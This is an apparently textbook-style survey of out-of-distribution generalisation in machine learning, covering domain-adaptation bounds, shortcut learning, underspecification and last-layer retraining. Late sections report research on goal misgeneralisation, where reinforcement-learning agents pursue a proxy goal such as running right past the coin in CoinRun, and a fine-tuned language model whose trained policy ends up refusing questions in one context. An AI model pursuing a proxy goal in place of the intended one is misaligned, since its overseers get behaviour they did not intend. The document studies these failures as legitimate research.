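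Transforming the inputs so that the two contexts look alike lowers the divergence, but the rule can still fail in the new context. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives an example in which it fails even though the transformed inputs match and the source error is low. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) similarly objects that the divergence compares only inputs, so it can be low when the relation between inputs and answers has changed. Such a change shows up in the bound's λ term.

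*Euclid's Gift* (2025), which trains vision-language models on geometry problems to improve their spatial reasoning, assumes that λ is negligible because a sufficiently strong model should do well on both kinds of task. The assumption is reasonable if the same question has the same answer in both contexts. But enlarging the class of rules to lower λ also adds pairs of rules that might disagree, so the divergence can only stay the same or grow.

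Newer bounds for training on several contexts also include a term for the shift between contexts. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) splits this term into changes in how common each class is, changes in the features, and the distance between the new context and a mixture of the old ones. *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (2026) uses a single term for the discrepancy between the old and new contexts.

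### What no algorithm can guarantee

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that, even under covariate shift, no algorithm is guaranteed to work unless the divergence and λ are both small. Their learner receives labelled examples from the old context and unlabelled examples from the new one. If both quantities are small, plain ERM is enough. If only one is small, then for any algorithm and any sample sizes there is a problem on which the error in the new context is at least ½, with probability at least ½.

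The proof for the case of a small divergence and a large λ uses points on a line, say 2,000 of them. The old context contains only the odd-numbered points, all with the answer 0, and the new context contains only the even-numbered ones. Each candidate rule gives the answer 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. Two such rules disagree on an interval, and every interval holds almost the same share of the odd points as of the even points, so the divergence is tiny.

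However, the even points might all have the answer 0 or all have the answer 1. The learner's data look the same in both cases, so it has to return the same rule. Whatever that rule is, its error rates in the two cases add up to 1, so it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them.

Covariate shift holds trivially in both cases, because it requires the same input to have the same distribution of answers in each context, and here the contexts share no inputs. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues argue that realistic data are often like this. Two patients rarely have identical records, so almost any pattern of diagnoses at the second hospital is consistent with covariate shift.

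They also examine reweighting, which gives more weight to the training examples that resemble the new context. They construct two problems that a learner cannot distinguish using its training data. Reweighting cuts the error on one from 100% to almost zero, given enough data, but raises the error on the other from zero to almost 100%.

The theorem counts against any promise of automatic adaptation from unlabelled data alone, whether the learner is a machine or a person. A doctor with the same records and no other knowledge would face the same limit, but doctors who change hospitals usually know something about how the two places are related, which supplies the missing assumption. The theorem also doesn't apply once the learner has some labelled examples from the new context. Among the first 20 diagnosed patients at the next hospital, feature A would agree with about 17 diagnoses and feature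 B with about 8.

Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples needed to adapt to a new context can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, however, most of these can be unlabelled examples from the new context, and no more labelled examples are needed than in ordinary learning.

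### Rules that use few features

The impossibility proofs concern worst cases, and learned rules often survive a change of context. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) offers an explanation of why these rules can still work on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which come from a distribution other than the training distribution.

The argument starts from a riddle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. Something is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue thereafter. Every emerald seen so far fits "emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "emeralds are green", but the two statements make different predictions for 2031. Goodman argued that we can't reject grue as needlessly complicated, because what counts as complicated depends on one's vocabulary. If "bleen" means blue until that date and green thereafter, people who grew up with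 "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter, so they would find green more complicated.

In the machine-learning version, a network learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs that all happen to have a red top-left pixel. Let x₁ be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let x₂ be 0 if that pixel is red and 1 if it is yellow. The rule x₁ fits the training data perfectly, and so does x₁ XOR x₂, which equals 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. On photographs with a yellow top-left pixel, the XOR rule labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat.

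Nobody expects a real network to do this, but neither the i.i.d. theorems nor the domain-adaptation bound rules it out. The two rules agree on all the training photographs and disagree on all those with a yellow pixel, so the ½ d term in the bound is 1 and the bound allows any error rate.

Aaronson and colleagues propose preferring sparse rules, which depend on few features. A rule is k-sparse if it uses at most k of the n features in the input. The rule x₁ uses one feature and the XOR rule uses two. Similarly, "green" depends only on the kind of stone, while "grue" also depends on the date.

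Their theorem concerns a true rule f and a learned rule h, both k-sparse. Let S be the set of features that at least one of them uses. Up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, the number of training examples needed is

m ≈ (v + k log n) / ε

Here v is the VC dimension of the candidate rules on any k features, the largest number of points that they can label in every possible way. With this many examples, it is very likely that every k-sparse rule that fits them all has an error of at most ε in any context where the features in S have the same joint distribution as in training, however the other features change. For linear rules that use 10 features out of a million, with ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 15,000 examples.

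This holds because whether h and f agree on a case depends only on the features in S. If those features have the same joint distribution in both contexts, h and f disagree equally often in both, so the ordinary guarantee also holds in the new context.

The condition applies to the features used by the learned rule as well as those used by the true rule. If the learner may use two features, it could still choose x₁ XOR x₂, and the theorem guarantees that rule's accuracy only where the top-left pixel stays red. The XOR rule is excluded only if the learner is limited to one feature.

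A rule's error can rise in a new context even when each feature, taken separately, has the same distribution as in training. Suppose the correct label is x₁, and x₁ and x₂ each equal 1 half the time and 0 otherwise in both contexts. If the two features are always equal in training but independent in the new context, a rule that predicts the label from x₂ makes no errors in training but is wrong 50% of the time in the new context.

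The condition also fails when the relevant features change, for example because the second hospital's patients are older. A version of the theorem still holds under some changes of this kind. If every combination of relevant features that is reasonably common in the new context was at least r times as common in training, the number of examples needed grows by a factor of about 1/r. If the new context often contains combinations that never occurred in training, r is zero and there is no guarantee.

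Concept shift breaks a further assumption, that one true rule holds in both contexts. For that case, and for noisy answers, Aaronson and colleagues prove a weaker bound:

R_Q(h) ≤ (opt + λ)/r + ε

where opt is the lowest risk of any k-sparse rule in the training context and λ is again the joint error. In the two-hospital case, A and B are single features, so sparsity gives no reason to prefer A. There opt is 0.05, λ is 0.30 and r is at most about 0.32, which puts the bound above 1.

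Whether sparsity solves Goodman's riddle depends on where the features come from. If the basic features were the date and whether a thing is grue or bleen, the sparse rule would be the wrong one. Aaronson and colleagues assume that a learner receives the world through distinguished features, such as sight and sound. They also extend the theorem to rules that depend on a few directions in the input space, so rotating the features makes no difference. But replacing green with grue is not a rotation, so the extension does not solve the riddle.

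US census data from 2024 illustrate the idea. A model was trained on Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then tested on Texans. A penalty on the model's weights controlled how many of the 711 available columns it used. Each accuracy below is the average of two accuracies, one for people above the threshold and one for people below it.

| Columns used | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
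|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

As the models went from using 102 columns to 702, accuracy barely changed in California but fell by more than nine points in Texas. Denser models also used columns whose distributions differed more between the states. This association does not test the theorem's condition, because Aaronson and colleagues measured the columns one at a time and do not know which ones the true rule uses. Some columns also represent categories found only among the Californians, so they are always zero for Texans, which may account for part of the drop.

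## Why training settles on shortcuts

In the two-hospital case, ERM produced a model that relied on feature B because using B led to fewer mistakes in the training hospital. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) named this behaviour shortcut learning. Researchers already knew it as dataset bias, among other names, and psychologists had seen it in animals, such as rats that seemed to tell the walls of a maze apart by colour but were smelling the paint.

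Geirhos and colleagues illustrate shortcut learning with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the other two corners. A simple network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer indicated shape, because it had learned to classify the objects by position rather than shape.

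An ordinary test set can expose overfitting but not a shortcut, because shortcuts fail only on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. More examples of the same kind seldom help, since most photographs of cows will still show grass. The network's design can matter more than the amount of data. A convolutional network, which detects the same patterns everywhere in an image, could not have learned the rule about corners.

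### Why a lower average error favours any predictive feature

Empirical risk measures only how well a rule answers the training examples. Relying on a feature that improves those answers lowers the risk, regardless of why the feature correlates with the correct answer or whether it still does in other contexts.

Weak shortcuts can therefore be worth using even when a better and more stable feature is available. Suppose feature A agrees with the diagnosis for 90% of patients in every hospital, while shortcuts B and C each agree for 85% in the training hospital. If half the patients are ill and the three features' errors are independent, the best rule there is a majority vote, which is wrong for 4.8% of patients, against 10% for A alone. At a hospital where B and C are right half the time, the vote is wrong for 30% of patients, while A alone is still wrong for 10%.

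Gradient descent starts using such features from the first step. Suppose a rule adds up weighted features, each coded as +1 or −1, and compares the total with zero. If all the weights start at zero, the first step changes each one in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is the fraction of training examples in which the feature agrees with the label. The value of 2p − 1 is 0.8 for A, 0.7 for B and C, and 0 for a feature unrelated to the disease.

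In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) compared ERM with an objective that penalises features whose link to the label varies between training contexts. They used texts with shortcuts of three origins. Sometimes the label produced the shortcut, as when they inserted a word that usually matched the article's topic. Sometimes a hidden cause influenced both the label and the shortcut, and sometimes the selection of examples favoured texts in which the two agreed. In all nine combinations of dataset and origin, ERM was more accurate than the alternative on data like the training data, by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points, but less accurate when they reversed the shortcut, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. They trained only a final linear layer and reversed the shortcuts completely, so the larger losses are probably greater than most real changes of context would cause.

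### The Waterbirds experiment

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, the standard test case for image shortcuts, from two existing collections of photographs. They cut each bird out of its picture and pasted it onto a background of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background.

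| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |

A rule that looked only at the background would be right about 95% of the time on these images, and wrong about every bird on the unusual background. The empirical risk barely registers the rarest group, because it weights each group's risk R_g by the group's share α_g of the data:

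R = Σ α_g R_g

Misjudging every waterbird on land would therefore raise the error by only 1.2 points.

Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to train a standard image network pretrained on ImageNet. It classified all the training images correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On test images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%. Much of what the network learned from the rare training images did not carry over to new images of the same kind.

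Regularisation, a usual remedy for overfitting, lowered accuracy on the worst group. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, average test accuracy was still 95.7%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%. When training stopped after one pass through the data, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. A network that cannot fit every training image gets the lowest average error when its mistakes fall on the small groups. Strong regularisation helped when Sagawa and colleagues combined it with group DRO, an objective that minimises the worst group's loss instead of the average loss.

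### Two mechanisms in a linear model

In Waterbirds, unlike the two-hospital case, the bird alone determines the label, so a rule that ignored the background could in principle make no mistakes. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) examines why ERM relies on shortcuts even in such easy tasks.

Their model is linear. Put in terms of birds, let y be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. Let s measure how strongly the bird's shape suggests a waterbird, and let b be +1 for a water background and −1 for land. The rule computes a score

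h = w_s · s + w_b · b

and answers "waterbird" if the score is positive. If some rule of this form classifies every training image correctly, gradient descent with the usual losses slowly approaches the max-margin rule. Up to a common scale, this is the rule with the smallest weights that give every training image a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

Suppose first that shape is equally clear in every image, so that s = y. Images with the usual background require w_s + w_b ≥ 1, and images with the unusual one require w_s − w_b ≥ 1. The smallest solution is w_s = 1 and w_b = 0. The max-margin rule therefore gives the background no weight, however strong the correlation is, as long as the training set contains some exceptions of each kind. In practice, trained models do use the background, so this simplest version does not reproduce their behaviour.

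Nagarajan and colleagues call the missing ingredient geometric skew. Real birds vary in how easy they are to recognise, and a large group will contain harder cases than a small one. Say that y · s is as low as 0.2 for some birds on the usual background, but never below 1 for the few on the unusual background. A rule that used shape alone would need w_s = 5 to give the hardest bird a score of 1. With the background as well, the requirements are

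0.2 w_s + w_b ≥ 1 and w_s − w_b ≥ 1

and the smallest solution is w_s = 5/3 and w_b = 2/3. The length of the weight vector falls from 5 to about 1.8, so the max-margin rule uses the background. If a hard bird then turns up on the unusual background, its score is 0.2 × 5/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, and the rule gets it wrong.

The general theorem allows the stable part of the input to have many dimensions. Let W_all be the length of the smallest weights that separate all the training images with a margin of 1 using stable features alone. Let W_min be the same quantity for only the images where the shortcut misleads. Then

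1 − 2√(W_min/W_all) ≤ w_b ≤ W_all/W_min − 1

If the exceptions are as hard to fit as the whole set, W_min equals W_all and w_b cannot be above zero. If there are very few exceptions, W_min/W_all is close to zero and w_b is at least about 1. Switching the background then changes the score by at least about 2, enough to overturn a correct answer with a margin of 1. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the required length grew with the number of training images for both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They suspect, but do not prove, that this happens because larger samples include rarer and harder images. The preference for small weights that helps explain benign overfitting can therefore also lead to a shortcut.

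Statistical skew arises because training stops after a finite time. Return to the case where s = y, and let the background match the bird with probability p. With an exponential loss, gradient descent minimises

p · exp(−(w_s + w_b)) + (1 − p) · exp(−(w_s − w_b))

The background's weight rises and levels off at ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), about 1.5 when p = 0.95. The shape's weight keeps growing, and the rule approaches the max-margin rule only as w_s becomes much larger than w_b. But w_s grows only logarithmically with training time, because the gradient shrinks with the loss. The ratio w_b/w_s is about 0.24 after 1,000 units of time and still 0.11 after a million. At a ratio of 0.24, the rule would misclassify a bird on the unusual background if the background signal were more than about four times as strong as in training.

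To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two versions of each image in a set, one where an added shortcut agreed with the label and one where it did not. They copied the agreeing versions until these outnumbered the others by ten to one. Copying adds no harder examples, so it leaves the geometry unchanged. Networks trained on this set were still more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut than networks trained on equal numbers of each version.

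They also prove that, within their class of easy tasks, linear rules do not rely on the shortcut when both skews are absent. They expect further mechanisms in deep networks, and one of their experiments suggests these may be hard to spot. They tinted most of a set of cat and dog photographs blue and the rest green, regardless of the animal. The accuracy of a network trained on these photographs still fell by at least 20% when all the test photographs were green.

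### Simplicity bias

Unlike a linear model, a neural network can learn complicated features, so it can also neglect them. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images that combined an easy feature, a handwritten digit on top, with a hard one, a photograph below. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class.

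Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using the digit alone. Swapping the photographs at random did not change their answers, while swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. The photographs were also informative, since one of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone to tell the cars from the trucks.

Shah and colleagues also built artificial data and measured each feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces its decision boundary needed, where fewer pieces meant a simpler feature. One feature needed only one piece but predicted the label 95% of the time, while each of the others needed six and predicted it perfectly. The networks relied on the simple feature and reached about 95% accuracy on test data, although networks of the same kind reached 100% when that feature was absent. Training several networks and combining their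 answers did not solve the problem.

ERM's criterion cannot explain this last failure. A rule with lower risk was available, there were enough examples to find it, and the test data came from the training distribution. The fault lies in how gradient descent searches the hypothesis class. However, the evidence comes from unusually clean data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier studies relied on semi-synthetic datasets because it is hard to define a "feature" in ordinary ones. They define the term rigorously and establish the bias, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

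### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the stable feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird was on the matching background. Its worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey, worst-group accuracy rose to 94%, nearly as high as for a network trained on grey backgrounds.

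The last layer of such a network is a linear rule that weighs the features computed by the earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers unchanged and replaced the last one with a new layer fitted to a small dataset in which the background did not predict the bird. They did the same for three other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | Shortcut | Worst-group accuracy, ERM | After retraining the last layer |
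|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Kind of bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences relate | Words such as "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% |

The improvement had a price in the old context. Average accuracy on Waterbirds, weighted as in the training set, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

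The new layer must be trained on a set with equally many examples from every group, so someone must know the shortcut and label it as well as the answer. The set can be small for Waterbirds, where Kirichenko and colleagues drew it from about 1,200 held-out images, keeping all of the smallest group and equally many from each of the others. When they trained the whole network from scratch on this set, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%, so the new layer's success depended mainly on features the network already had.

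In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), Hill, LaBonte and colleagues varied the size of the minority groups from 5% of the majority groups' size up to parity. Retraining the last layer gave clear gains only when the new set was better balanced than the training set. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the results closely tracked those of ordinary training on equally balanced data. Earlier work had reported gains even when the new set was as skewed as the original one, but Hill, LaBonte and colleagues argue that those gains came from steps that improved the balance indirectly, such as giving more weight to examples that the first network got wrong. Retraining the last layer takes little computation, but it still needs balanced data.

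How well a network learns the stable feature also depends on its pretraining. Without ImageNet pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues' network had a worst-group accuracy of 6.9% on Waterbirds, and retraining the last layer raised this only to 53.9%. A network pretrained on ImageNet reached 88.7% with just a new last layer, without any training on the skewed Waterbirds images. Much of what the network used to recognise birds therefore came from ImageNet. Pretraining mattered less on CelebA, where retraining the last layer gave 85.0% without it.

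The digit-and-photograph images also gave mixed results. When the digit matched the photograph in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could recover the photograph's class almost as well as a network trained on photographs alone. When the digit always matched, as in Shah and colleagues' experiment, the new layer did about as well as one on a network trained only on digits, which reached 61.4%. Simplicity bias can thus stop a network from learning a hard feature if an easy one always matches it in the training data, but a few exceptions may be enough for the network to learn the hard feature without relying on it.

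*Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026) identifies another limit of last-layer retraining. Many image networks average each feature over all positions in the picture before the last layer, which mixes signals from the object and its surroundings. The last layer can then suppress the shortcut only by losing some of the stable signal. Chew and Wang measured this on images that paired a digit with a photograph, swapping one half at a time and recording how much the network's output changed. The photograph, which carried the stable signal, accounted for 69.9% of the effect under ERM, 81.6% after last-layer retraining, and 95.6% in a network trained without the correlation.

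Replacing the plain average with a learned weighting of positions, trained together with the last layer on balanced data, raised the photograph's share to 95.2%. The benefit was smaller on Waterbirds without pretraining, where accuracy on the minority groups was 67.4% under ERM, 73.3% with a new last layer and 74.6% with the learned weighting. Poor features in the earlier layers therefore probably remained the main obstacle.

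Last-layer retraining also gives more modest results outside the standard benchmarks. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert examined it on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) and concluded that it can improve the worst group's accuracy but leaves the network susceptible to shortcuts. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar limit with ImageNet networks, which tend to classify objects by texture. When shape and texture pointed to different classes, their network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on images stripped of their usual texture raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images gave 81.4%.

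## Equal training scores, different behaviour elsewhere

In the two-hospital case, ERM picked feature B because it led to fewer mistakes in training. Often, though, many rules score about equally well, like the spam rules based on "prize" and "winner". D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline (the data, the class of rules and the training procedure together) underspecified if it can return many rules with nearly the same risk on the training distribution. This is a problem when those rules behave differently outside that distribution.

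Underspecification and shortcut learning can overlap, but they produce different patterns of failure. If a shortcut lowers the average error, every well-trained model should use it, and all of them should fail in much the same way in a new context. With underspecification, models from the same pipeline fail to different degrees, because the rule that training returns depends on chance details such as the random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. Giving up a useful shortcut lowers accuracy in the old context, but fixing underspecification does not, because it means choosing a better rule from among those that perform equally well there.

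D'Amour and colleagues give an example from epidemiology. In a standard model of an epidemic, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate

β − 1/D

Early case counts can therefore be used to estimate this difference, but not β or D separately. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, so the two settings fit the early weeks equally well. But the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts 4.5%. In a simulation by D'Amour and colleagues, the starting guess for D determined which forecast the fitting procedure returned.

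### Retraining the same model

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in real systems by training the same model several times, usually changing only the random seed. They checked that the copies scored nearly the same on ordinary test data, then gave them stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour. A stress test may score a model separately on different groups of patients, use data that differ from the training data in a known way, or change one detail of an input that should not affect the answer.

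For photographs, they trained 50 copies of a standard network on ImageNet. They also made 30 fine-tuned copies of a larger network that others had pretrained on about 300 million images. The table gives the average accuracy across copies, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Test images | Standard network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
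| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The scores of the standard network's copies varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on the altered ones. More pretraining raised accuracy everywhere but didn't remove the variation.

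The medical imaging results are similar but less clear-cut. Ten copies of a network for detecting diabetic eye disease differed more from one another on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set, and chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.007). D'Amour and colleagues also compared the accuracy of ten copies of a skin-condition classifier across four skin types. Accuracy varied between copies more than sampling noise would easily explain for only one type (p = 0.03), which is weak evidence given that they tested four.

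Their study of health records shows how the variation can affect individual patients. The model predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Doctors diagnose the condition from the level of creatinine in the blood. Hospitals routinely test it in the morning, but an evening test often means that staff are already worried. The time of a test therefore helps predict the injury, though it reflects hospital practice more than kidney function.

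D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions, with five seeds for each of three network designs. They then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. For predictions made between midnight and 6 a.m., the gap between the best and worst versions grew modestly, from 1.2 to 2.0 points on their accuracy measure. Individual decisions were much less stable. When they moved early-morning cases to the evening, 1,700 of one version's warnings disappeared, as did 1,663 from another version that differed only in its seed. Only 646 of the lost warnings were common to both.

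A version trained without the time of day predicted kidney injury at least as well as the others. However, the time of day could still be recovered from this version's internal features with 85% accuracy, because other columns in the records carry the same information. Deleting a suspect column may therefore not stop a model from using the information it contained.

The problem affects linear models as well as neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models to predict eye pressure from genes, each using a different selection from genetic variants that nearly always occur together. The models did about equally well on British people in the UK Biobank, a large health database. On participants of other ancestry, errors varied far more between models, and a model's rank was almost unrelated to its rank on the British participants (a correlation of 0.135).

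### One hundred copies of a language model

The widest spread in behaviour comes from a language task. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MultiNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

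On held-out MultiNLI examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which simple shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that the first sentence implies the second if it contains all of the second's words. This fails when the subject and object are swapped, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On these swaps, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. Across all pairs with misleading word overlap, it ranged from 5% to 55% and averaged 28%.

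An average so far below chance means that most copies relied on the shortcut. Training favoured the shortcut in general, and the seed determined how heavily each copy relied on it. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the copies that coped with word overlap and the copies that failed lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss separated by higher loss. Further training on the same data would therefore be unlikely to turn a bad copy into a good one.

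D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with five separately pretrained versions of a larger BERT, fine-tuning each 20 times. The pretraining seed also affected the results, and the correlation between the models' rankings on MultiNLI and HANS was only 0.07.

Recent models show the same pattern. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), the error rate of a language model adapted to transcribe speech had a spread across six random seeds of 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from its training collection and 8.57 points on a different collection. Across three seeds of a model with 8 billion parameters, the spreads were 0.06 and 2.66 points.

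### Goals that earn the same reward

Reinforcement learning has a version of this problem in which two goals earn the same reward throughout training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates it with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. The researchers trained a neural network, called the agent, for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. They then tested the agent on levels with the coin in random places.

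The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. An agent that got stuck or died would show a failure of capability instead. "Goal" here only describes behaviour. In training, the agent's behaviour fits both the intended reward R and another reward R′, but in the new context it fits only R′.

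Several descriptions could fit the agent's behaviour, since the coin had always stood beside a wall. To test whether the agent had learned to "go right" or "go to the wall", Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The agent continued through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023), a company paper that promotes its own remedy, reports results from 50,000 levels with a randomly placed coin. A conventionally trained agent collected the coin 59.1% of the time. A player that moved right and jumped at random, ignoring the coin, collected it 55.5% of the time. The agent's skill at avoiding monsters could explain the difference. Someone who saw only the 59.1% might have thought the agent was seeking the coin with moderate success.

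When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. By Armstrong and colleagues' figure, an agent that ignored the coin would fail to collect it in about 45% of those levels, so the two goals would differ by only about 0.9% of the available reward. That difference was apparently enough for training to favour collecting the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere in the level.

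A system can still learn the wrong rule when its training data distinguish that rule from the intended one. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the agents still used location as a guide until the region was quite large.

Behaviour in these experiments was consistent across seeds, so the agents' goals were not a matter of chance. The reward was compatible with more than one goal, and some built-in preference of the training procedure determined which one the agent learned, much as simplicity bias does for image features. Such preferences can be hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time.

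*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two goals call for the same best behaviour in every training situation, a training process that guarantees only capable, optimal behaviour in those situations may produce an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The result does not establish how likely this is. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to use an agent's training history to predict which goal it will follow, so far only in a toy setting.

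### Choosing between policies in a language model

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a language model in which training on one context destroys performance in another, even though the questions are identical. They wrote example responses for two policies, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each response to a prompt. "Alice" answers multiple-choice science questions correctly when the prompt begins with "Distribution: A" and refuses when it begins with "Distribution: B". "Bob" does the reverse. Each response starts with the policy's name to show which one is active.

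They took 375 questions and wrote out both policies' responses under both labels, which gave 1,500 examples. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, on these examples, producing a mixture that responded as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 480 prompts, all with label A. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, not on the name.

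Accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65. Under label B it fell from 0.40 to 0. The model now almost always responded as Alice, who refuses questions with label B. Training on label B instead had the same effect with the labels reversed.

The result survived several changes to the design:

| Version | Accuracy in the trained context | Accuracy in the other context |
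|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, as above | 40% → 63% | 40% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, a larger model | 46% → 92% | 44% → 0% |
| Wrong answers in place of refusals | 40% → 65% | 40% → 15% |
| No labels, two different question collections | 17% → 34% | 37% → 0% |
| English or Chinese reasoning in place of names | 38% → 87% | 55% → 11% |

A proposition explains what happens in an idealised case. Suppose the model is a weighted mixture of fixed policies πᵢ:

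π(y | x) = Σ wᵢ πᵢ(y | x), with wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / Σ exp(ηⱼ)

Training can change only the numbers ηᵢ. Let rᵢ be policy i's average reward on the training prompts and r̄ = Σ wᵢrᵢ the average reward of the mixture. Gradient ascent on r̄ then changes each ηᵢ at the rate

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

So ηᵢ rises when policy i's reward is above the average and falls when it is below. If Alice's reward under label A is 0.6 and Bob's is 0, an equal mixture has an average reward of 0.3, so Alice's η starts to rise at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's starts to fall at the same rate. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the weight of every policy with less than the highest reward tends to zero, regardless of how that policy would do in other contexts.

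The proposition also covers ties, so it gives a simple account of underspecification. If two policies share the highest reward, the one that starts with more weight increases its lead. Let vᵢ = exp(−ηᵢ), so that wᵢ/wⱼ = vⱼ/vᵢ. Training lowers both v's by the same amount. If vᵢ starts at 1 and vⱼ at 3, the ratio of the weights is 3, and once both v's have fallen by 0.5, it is 2.5/0.5, or 5. Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the leading policy eventually displaces the other completely.

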